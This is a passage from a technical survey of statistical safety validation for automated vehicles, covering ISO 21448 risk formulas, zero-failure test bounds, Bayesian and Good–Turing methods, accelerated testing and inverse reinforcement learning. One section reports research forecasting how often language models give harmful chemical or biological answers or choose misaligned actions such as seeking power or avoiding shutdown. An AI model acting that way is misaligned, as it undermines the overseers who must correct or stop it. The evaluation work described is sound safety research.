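*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's activities clause by clause. Engineers specify the function (clause 5), identify hazardous behaviours and decide how much risk is acceptable (clause 6), and then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). If the risk is too high, they improve a component or restrict the function (clause 8), update the specification and start again. Once the risk seems acceptable, they plan the tests (clause 9), evaluate known scenarios (clause 10) and unknown ones (clause 11), and review all the evidence before recommending release (clause 12). Clause 13 extends the search to cars already in use.

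Clause 10 mainly covers verification, with separate parts for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. For the lorry on wet asphalt, engineers know what to test and what result to expect. They could check whether the sensors detect the lorry through spray, whether the planner commands braking early enough, whether the brakes deliver the force, and whether the whole car stops in time.

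They have no such list for clause 11. They must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, and the recommended methods include exploring real-world scenarios and long-term tests with a fleet. The clause titles in ISO's draft standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), referred only to hazardous scenarios, in Areas 2 and 3. The final titles refer to known and unknown scenarios in general, which fits the work better because a tester who comes across a new scenario does not yet know whether the car will handle it.

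Much of the search for unknown unsafe scenarios takes place before anyone drives. According to Putze and colleagues, clause 7 calls for a systematic analysis based on expert knowledge, which inductive, deductive or exploratory methods can support. Inductive analysis works forward from a possible weakness, such as a camera blinded by low sun, to what the car might do, while deductive analysis works back from a hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake, to its possible causes. The draft's annexes also include guidance on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines what would happen if each control command were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration.

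Engineers can also vary a scenario's parameters. With ten values each for speed, grip, rain, light, lorry position and lorry type, there are a million combinations. *Combinatorial testing* selects a much smaller set, for example one in which every pair of values occurs at least once. This can reveal a failure that needs both low sun and a wet road, even if nobody suspected that combination. However, Betschinske and colleagues point out that this sampling assumes the car's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested values, which is not always true. A learned controller might brake correctly at 20 and 25 m/s and fail at 22.

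A more basic limit of sampling is that it only varies parameters somebody has listed. If nobody listed how reflective the lorry is, a million simulated runs will not include the polished tanker. Real traffic can include it, but only as often as polished tankers turn up. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to write a scenario description that covers every real-world influence. They also found no thresholds in the literature for how much coverage is enough.

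### How much risk is acceptable

An *acceptance criterion* represents the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the standard does not supply a number. A criterion might be an accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. It can also be a comparison with something drivers are known to cope with. In one of ISO's examples, engineers compare an unwanted push from a lane-keeping system with the effect of a gust of side wind.

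Betschinske and colleagues list several rationales from the standard for choosing a criterion:

- *As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP): developers reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
- *Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM): the system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face.
- *Positive risk balance* (PRB): the system prevents more harm than it causes.
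- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB): the system is at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

The standard's Annex C.2 applies this to emergency-braking systems that brake when there is nothing to brake for. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the example compares its rate with that of rear-end collisions caused by people. If all vehicles in a country drove 600 billion km in a year and had 300,000 such collisions (invented figures), the benchmark would be one per 2 million km. The annex uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the benchmark stricter. Betschinske and colleagues note that the comparison is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a collision, and lenient in another, because an emergency-braking system cannot prevent every collision that people cause. A system could therefore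 match the human rate and still do more harm than good.

Putze and colleagues find the mandatory parts of the standard weak here. Clause 6 only separates zero from non-zero severity and controllability, and it ignores exposure. ISO 26262 grades all three, and the newer standard gives no general reason for the simplification. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require a numerical risk estimate, although the standard's main examples of acceptance rationales are quantitative. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a purely qualitative argument, and the calculation that follows is only guidance.

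### Deriving a validation target

A *validation target* is a measurable amount of evidence for arguing that the acceptance criterion is met. Suppose the criterion for the braking car is at most 10⁻⁸ injuries of a certain severity per hour of driving, or one in 100 million hours. Engineers could drive until they had enough hours without an injury, but this would take far too long. Annex C.2 instead works back from the injury to the behaviour that causes it:

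A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here needless braking. The other factors are conditional probabilities. With invented numbers, they could be:

- P(E|HB) = 0.05, the probability that another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes needlessly
- P(C|E) = 0.1, the probability that its driver cannot avoid a collision
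- P(S|C) = 0.1, the probability that the collision causes an injury of the stated severity

Their product is 0.0005, so one needless braking in 2,000 leads to such an injury. The acceptable rate of needless braking is therefore 2,000 times the acceptable rate of injury:

R_HB = 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.0005 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is one needless braking in 50,000 hours. The remaining step is to work out how long the car has to drive without one. The annex assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of no event in τ hours is then e^(−R_HB × τ). The engineers choose τ so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a small chance, 1 − α, of completing the test without an event:

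τ = −ln(1 − α) ÷ R_HB

Here α is the confidence level, though Betschinske and colleagues use α for the permitted error. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so τ is about 150,000 hours. Counting injuries directly would take about 300 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about two months to drive 150,000 hours and more than 340 years to drive 300 million.

If the car brakes needlessly even once, it fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the engineers can't extend the run afterwards, because this would give an inadequate car a higher chance of passing than the stated confidence allows. The engineers could allow one needless braking from the start, but the target would then be about 237,000 hours.

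The reduction in test hours comes entirely from the three probabilities, which the test does not check. Suppose the car mostly drives in dense traffic, where another vehicle is close behind in 50% of cases instead of 5%. One needless braking in 200 now leads to an injury, so the acceptable rate of needless braking falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the target rises to 1.5 million hours. Engineers who had stopped after 150,000 clean hours would have shown only that injuries occur less than once in 10 million hours, a limit ten times higher than the risk they meant to allow.

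### Gaps in the definitions and the formula

Putze and colleagues began with the definitions and found them circular. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. It can't be defined by its causes, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, because the definitions of those terms already refer to it. The missing definition affects the calculation of R_HB, which depends on counting hazardous behaviours. One team might count light, needless braking on an empty road while another ignores it, and they would get different rates from the same test drive.

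Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines independently as physical injury or damage to a person's health. A hazard is then any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They also want controllability to include what the automated system does, since ISO 26262 refers only to the people involved. ISO's catalogue lists *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as due for revision, which would be a chance to make such changes.

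Another objection to the formula is that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain. The severity of a collision depends on both how hard the car braked and whether the driver behind lost control of the situation, so P(S|C) should be P(S|C, E, HB).

The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. If needless braking and sudden swerving can both cause the same type of injury, and engineers allow each the full 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car can meet both targets and still cause that injury at twice the acceptable rate.

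The annex also assumes that field data supply the three probabilities, but these can depend on the system. In the ice example, a car that uses motorways more often will follow more trucks, and so will one whose operational design domain is limited to traffic jams. Engineers therefore can't take the probability of having a truck ahead from general traffic statistics unless they have reason to think those statistics apply to their car. For a learned policy, this probability could change with each retraining, for instance if the new version spends more time in the busiest lane.

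To repair the formula, Putze and colleagues add up all the identified routes to a harm. Each route combines a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The table shows the calculation for two ways falling ice can injure someone in the car. The numbers are invented and apply to one hour of driving.

| Factor | Car stays too close to an icy truck | Car tries to swerve around falling ice |
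|---|---|---|
| P(T), the triggering condition occurs | 10⁻³ (ice on the truck) | 10⁻⁶ (ice falls) |
| P(B given T), the car responds hazardously | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| P(E given B and T), the situation becomes dangerous | 10⁻³ (ice falls) | 0.2 (another vehicle blocks the next lane) |
| P(H given E, B and T), someone is injured | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Product | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total is 8 × 10⁻⁹, within the limit of 10⁻⁸. The sum counts an injury twice if it involves both routes, so it can overstate the risk but not understate it. A more exact formula exists, but it has more terms and so needs more validation. Each factor also needs its own evidence or a reason why an approximation is good enough, so a single validation target is no longer enough.

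The repair does not solve the problem of unknown scenarios, because it assumes that harm occurs only through the identified routes, so the sum covers only Area 2. If ice from an oncoming truck adds another 5 × 10⁻⁹ and nobody has thought of it, the real total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the limit even though every number in the table is correct.

A fleet test can account for unknown triggering conditions because it counts every needless braking that someone recognises, whether the cause was a road sign on the engineers' list or a reflection that nobody had anticipated. Unknown conditions affect the result in proportion to how often the fleet meets them. However, engineers must still have identified needless braking as a behaviour to count.

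### Shorter tests and targets for components

Annex C.6 of the standard describes ways to reduce the test driving required. One is to estimate the rate of a rare hazardous behaviour by multiplying the rate of a more frequent event that precedes it by the probability that this event leads to the behaviour. Betschinske and colleagues describe how this applies to needless braking, since the software sometimes wrongly predicts a collision but doesn't brake. If at most one false prediction in 100 led to braking, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ needless brakings per hour would become a limit of 2 × 10⁻³ false predictions per hour. About 1,850 hours of driving without a false prediction could show that the car meets this second limit, if the permitted 5% error is divided equally between the two estimates.

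The engineers must also show that no more than one in 100 false predictions leads to braking. This takes at least 368 false predictions without any braking. At two per thousand hours, collecting them on the road would take 184,000 hours, more than the original target. Recordings from earlier systems could supply them, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that the false predictions in the old data must have the same distribution as those in the new data.

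Redundancy is another option. If two sensing channels each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only once in a million encounters, so engineers can test each channel against a much easier target. The calculation fails if the channels share a weakness. For example, two networks trained on the same recordings could both miss the polished tanker.

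Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios, and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They describe their ratings as subjective, but they identify specific gaps. For example, no established method shows that recordings made with one set of sensors remain valid for another.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a safety requirement for the whole system among perception components. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that assigns each contributor its average share of a joint result. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) proposes linking each identified cause of a hazard to a class of scenarios with its own coverage and confidence targets. Both approaches make known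 hazards easier to check, but they need a list of causes or requirements to start from.

Limits for components are called *performance targets*, a term ISO 21448 uses but doesn't define. An example would be a limit on how often a sensor may report a car that isn't there. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a detector that meets such a target under one condition also meets it under another. The detector was a group of four neural networks that looked for cars in laser-scanner data, and it rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Patel and Jung chose the threshold under one condition to limit the average share of wrong detections among those accepted, then used it unchanged under another.

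When a threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep the share of wrong detections within 10%, the share was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty separated right detections from wrong ones did not get worse, so it did not reveal this increase. Some transferred thresholds met a stricter limit of 1%, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The detector therefore ignored most of the cars it had correctly found, and a driving system could easily hit one of them.

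These results assume that recorded frames are independent, but frames from the same drive show much the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could not tell whether any threshold met the 1% limit. At 95% confidence, engineers need at least 299 error-free recordings per condition to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. One of the two public datasets had 150 recordings in its validation set, and the other had 45. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how much data such claims need than about how this detector behaves in rain. It also shows why engineers can't simply apply evidence from one triggering condition to another.

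Research on the standard as a whole is still limited. Patel, Jung and Khatun's search returned 1,014 records, including duplicates, and their review covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. They propose future work on how uncertainty in learned perception affects SOTIF analysis, and on frameworks for modelling scenarios and generating tests. They also observe that no standard conditions exist for specifying the intended functionality, so developers have to keep adjusting it as they learn how the system works in practice and how its use differs between cultures.

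### When "intended" means "specified"

Putze and colleagues raise another problem, which a better formula would not resolve. ISO equates the intended functionality with the specified one, so SOTIF deals only with the safety of the specification. But the specification can differ from what the engineers intend, and both can differ from what society demands.

A note in the SOTIF standard acknowledges that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match what the driver expects. The standard also counts gaps in the specification as functional insufficiencies, and engineers can find some of these gaps without knowing the missing requirement. For example, if a cruise control with a learned following distance keeps causing collisions, its objective is inadequate, whatever its developers intended.

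This makes part of the method usable for a policy with an inferred objective. Engineers can write down the injuries they want to prevent, set acceptable rates and test against them, even if nobody can fully describe good driving. They still have to decide which behaviour to count as hazardous. Needless braking is fairly easy to recognise, because there is nothing in front of the car. It is harder to say whether a following gap of 1.1 seconds is hazardous, a fair reading of what the driver wants, or a habit learned from an impatient driver. A fleet could complete 150,000 hours with no recorded hazardous behaviour only because nobody had written down what should count. If the car has also learned to keep merging drivers out of its lane, and never injures anyone by doing so, the calculation leaves that behaviour out, however much people object to it.

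## What statistics allow passing tests to show about rare failures

The target of 150,000 hours without needless braking, which the SOTIF calculation produced in the previous section, is one case of a more general result. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each test. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05, for the same 95% confidence as before, gives a limit that for large n is close to

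p = 3 ÷ n

If a braking controller stops in time in all 3,000 tests, its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 1 in a million at the same confidence takes 3 million tests without a failure.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. If a company tested 100 controllers that were all just worse than the limit, about five would pass.

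The SOTIF standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues note that its example uses 67%. Raising this to 99% multiplies the required distance by more than four. They also looked at sequential testing, in which engineers check the evidence continuously and stop once it is strong enough. At 99% confidence, this needs less driving than the zero-failure test only if the engineers accept a chance of about 92% or more of rejecting a system that is better than required.

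### When the bound holds

The tests must be independent. If the 3,000 stops consist of 30 set-ups repeated 100 times each, and every repeat gives the same result, the engineers have only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. Real systems rarely meet this condition exactly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned movement. They call independence an approximation at best, because successive decisions concern nearly the same scene.

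The system must also stay the same during testing. Retraining the braking controller after test 2,900 leaves 100 tests of the new version, and the first 2,900 count only if someone can show that the change did no harm.

Finally, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose the controller never fails in dry weather but fails once in 50 encounters in rain. If only 30 of the 3,000 tests take place in rain, the controller has a 55% chance of passing them all. Customers who meet 20% of their obstacles in rain would see a failure rate of 0.4%, four times the supposed limit. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another. More tests of the same kind only make the estimate for the wrong environment more precise.

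All of this assumes that testers recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only half of the failures, the limit on the actual failure rate is 6 ÷ n. Failures can be hard to recognise: when Salako and Muhammad's monitor brakes and nothing happens, for example, someone has to use a model to work out what would have happened without the braking. Their calculations don't account for errors in these judgements.

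### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads. In 2013, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

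Even good cars will probably be involved in some deaths over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so this takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They also calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting the improvement, and a test of 11 billion miles would have an 80% chance. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

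| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark is uncertain too. People do not report every injury or crash, and the American traffic death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, had since fallen. Kalra and Paddock treated the benchmark as exactly known, so their distances are minimums.

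One objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system safety mailing list, is that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is right, but most of those cars would belong to customers, so the evidence would arrive after release. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to the end of 2025, and no single version of its software drove them all. Road tests before release therefore cannot cover enough miles to prove a low death rate, but a large fleet can still measure injuries and crashes, which are common enough to count.

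### An older limit

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their work was prompted by requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. Such a figure is not absurd, since even at that rate, 1,000 airliners would have about a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a system had achieved it.

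They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 90% chance of running another 111. The observer would need to watch 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program had a 50% chance of running another 10⁹ hours without a failure.

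Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a command and control system to estimate the mean time to the next failure after each repair. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain confidence in a repair was another long run without failures.

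Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining other kinds of evidence gives more confidence, but not dramatically more. A good record with similar products helps a little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes give 92%. Adding a second, separately written program helps less than one might hope, because programs by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which can differ from the real ones. The argument is over thirty years old, but better prediction methods do not change it, because it rests on how little information a run without failures contains.

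### Counting prior evidence conservatively

Before a road test, engineers usually have results from simulation and track tests, and experience with earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the road-test results. They begin with a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But few people could defend a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An engineer may be able to justify that statement, but infinitely many distributions fit it.

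*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part that the engineer can justify. Among all the distributions that fit, it finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence a that the braking controller's failure probability is at most ε, and needs to show that it is at most some higher limit b. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst distribution has only two possible values. It puts weight a on the value in the good range that makes the observed record least likely, and the remaining weight on the value above b that makes the record most likely. For n passes and no failures, these values are ε and b, and the remaining confidence is

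a(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a required limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, with ε set to 1 in 100,000. The zero-failure bound alone would require 30,000 passes.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Passes needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior can greatly shorten the test, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that it could reduce the testing of automated cars to a feasible amount. But the reduction comes from the prior, as the last row shows, so the evidence for the prior matters at least as much as the test. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence would require eight similar earlier products that all met the target. Few companies have eight, and there is no accepted measure of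 how similar two programs are. Betschinske and colleagues add that small software changes can make experience with an earlier system unrepresentative. They recommend starting with no preference among failure rates until there is a standard way to set priors.

One failure can cancel this reduction in testing. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence also assumes that no controller fails less than once in a million encounters. If one test fails, the total number of tests needed rises from 8,300 to about 54,000. A nearly perfect controller would hardly ever fail a test, so the failure is strong evidence against the controller being that good.

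Salako and Muhammad found that the outcome also depends on what the log records about a failure. Their monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor who sets a minimum for the two failure probabilities together, but not for each one, can't exclude the possibility that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. In the worst case, one logged needless intervention then rules out that the monitor is good, so confidence falls to zero and no number of later passes restores it. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the same assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of passes. The less detailed log gives the more optimistic answer, even though the method is designed to be cautious. Setting a minimum for each type of failure prevents confidence from falling to zero, but it requires evidence about each type.

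### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

These calculations require someone to define in advance what counts as a failure. The SOTIF standard's unknown scenarios raise the different question of how often the car will meet a kind of event that has not occurred in any test. I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours and engineers sort every unusual event into kinds, such as a mattress on the road or a horse in the fast lane. They find 40 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate of new kinds is the number seen once divided by the time:

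40 ÷ 100,000 = one new kind every 2,500 hours

To see why, suppose a kind occurs λ times an hour on average. The probability that the fleet does not meet it in T hours is e^(−λT), so it contributes λe^(−λT) to the rate at which new kinds will appear. The probability of meeting it exactly once is λTe^(−λT), which is T times that contribution. The same ratio holds for the totals over all kinds, so dividing the number seen once by T gives the rate of new kinds. The engineers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

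The counts also give the estimate's margin of error. If the fleet met another 15 kinds exactly twice, the standard error on the 40 is √(40 + 2 × 15), or about 8.4, so the true interval between new kinds is probably between about 1,800 and 4,300 hours.

The estimate holds only for driving like the test driving. If the fleet drove in California in summer, the 40 kinds include no black ice, so the estimate does not cover a winter in Norway. Good–Turing corrects only for events that could have happened where the fleet drove but were too rare to turn up. Betschinske and colleagues similarly point out that if the method of collecting scenarios is inadequate, even unlimited driving may never cover everything.

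The estimate also leaves out severity. The next new kind may be a harmless parade float or an overturned tanker that the car drives into. Engineers could count only the kinds in which the car behaved hazardously. If it did so in 2 of the 40, new hazardous kinds would appear about once in 50,000 hours, but two events are a weak basis for a rate and don't show how severe the next one will be. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. If they treat every breed of dog as a separate kind, they will find more kinds seen once than if they group them all under "animal".

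### Accelerated testing

*Importance sampling* gets more information from a test by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting the result. Suppose a vehicle cuts in dangerously close in 1 of 10,000 merges, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those cases. Its crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 merges, so engineers would have to simulate 5 million ordinary merges to see about 100 crashes. If they instead make every tenth merge a close one, they see about 100 crashes in only 5,000 merges. Close merges are then 1,000 times too common, so the engineers count each crash as one thousandth of a crash. This gives 0.1 crashes in 5,000 merges, which is again 1 in 50,000.

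In the best-known result, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to drive the vehicles around a test car and create such encounters. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the networks learned from the few dangerous ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The same evaluation in ordinary traffic would have required 1,000 to 100,000 times as much driving.

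The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If close merges actually happen once in 1,000 times, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, however many merges the engineers simulate. The method can also miss failures outside the situations it makes more common, such as a car that sometimes brakes for no reason on an empty road. Choosing which situations to make more common gets harder as the number of relevant parameters grows.

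Road tests have many such parameters. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found many studies that used importance sampling in simulated scenarios, but none that used it to justify a shorter road test. Engineers can choose routes where a system often fails, but they may not know whether the route causes the failures or only coincides with them. The only way to shorten a test that seemed safe to Betschinske and colleagues was to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have also used importance sampling in end-to-end tests of automated vehicles, and cite a call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop scenario-based tests and estimating the remaining risk.

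### Combining simulated and real tests

Simulated results can make a small number of road tests more informative without replacing them. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines paired tests, in which the same scenario runs on the road and in a simulator, with many scenarios that run only in the simulator. Suppose engineers want the average distance a car keeps from others at junctions. If the simulated distances are smaller on average in the paired scenarios than in the simulator-only ones, the road tests probably included unusually tight junctions, so the engineers adjust the road average upwards. The simulator does not have to be accurate on average, provided both sets are drawn from the same mix of scenarios. If it always overstates distances by 2 m, that error is in both simulated averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

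The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. With n road tests and k additional simulations, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

With ample simulation, this approaches 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, 100 road tests are equivalent to about 526, and at ρ = 0.3 to only about 110. Experiments described later measure how well the stages agree in practice.

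Luo and colleagues tested this on real drives that they had rebuilt in a simulator. The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the lane centre, and the variance fell by roughly 70% to 83%. For the distance at junctions, 138 paired tests plus 781 simulations gave the same precision as 807 road tests. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, however, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations hardly changed the variance. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to about 0.62, but the training used up some of the pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

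The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues state that it does not cover the extremes that matter most for safety. For example, if none of the 138 road tests ends in a collision, the real results are all the same and cannot be correlated with the simulated ones. The method therefore works better for common measures such as following distance. Luo and colleagues also assume that both sets of scenarios come from the conditions of real use, but testers often pick the interesting ones.

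Betschinske and colleagues describe another approach, in which each stage supplies a different part of the calculation. Road data show how often each type of scenario occurs per hour, and simulation shows how often the car fails in it. If close merges occur twice an hour and one in a million causes a collision, and stationary queues occur once every ten hours and one in 100,000 causes a collision, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. Errors in either part carry over into the total, which, like the SOTIF sum, leaves out unlisted scenarios.

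Release can also happen in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict safe operation only for a limited period ahead. If that period passes without failures, the additional evidence supports a longer prediction and so a larger deployment. This limits the risk while evidence is scarce. Other recent work applies evidence from before a software change to the new version, but only under assumptions such as that the change was an improvement. For a retrained policy, developers would need separate evidence that the retraining improved it.

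### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A pass or fail verdict omits how close the test came to failing. *Extreme value theory* uses that information. It fits a curve to the most extreme results and extends it to unobserved results. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied it to measures of how close cars came to colliding in ordinary traffic. The resulting predictions of collision rates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test, but they depended heavily on which measure of closeness was used.

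*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, applies the same theory to language models. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or thousand requests before millions of people use it. The same request can produce different answers, so each request has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. A request that looks safe in one trial may have a p of 0.1%. The riskiest requests matter most, and the highest p among them rises as the number of requests grows.

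The method measures p for every test request and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The theory predicts that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the riskiest request in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

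To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

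In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues studied misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They varied the instructions a developer gives a model in advance and asked the model to choose between two actions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no instruction in the small test had made such a choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's actions may differ from its answers.

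The largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a deployed model may receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they lacked the resources to check this at full scale. The line is also based on ten points, so an unusual test set can tilt it. The test requests came from the same source as the requests being forecast, so the results do not cover users who change their requests in response to the model's answers, or behaviour that depends on a cue missing from every test request.

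## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an inferred objective

If a cue is present in every test, the results can't show what a policy would do without it. Similarly, when developers infer an objective from recordings of what people did, they can't tell how that objective depends on anything that never varied in the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind don't help.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

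Nobody drives perfectly, so inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people fall short of the reward they pursue. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one that is still in wide use. Each path has feature counts f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the reward for a path is the sum of these counts multiplied by weights θ. The probability that a driver takes the path is

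P(path) = e^(θ·f) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all the paths available. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes but expects costly ones to be rare. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the drivers' average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. The learner corrects each weight in proportion to the gap between the predicted and recorded counts until they match.

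Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with 22 features describing roads and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the learned model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure for always taking the fastest route was 72.4%. If the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a learner that matches their feature counts gets as much reward as they do, even if its own weights are wrong. This holds only for the situations in which the counts match.

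### The child and the lamp

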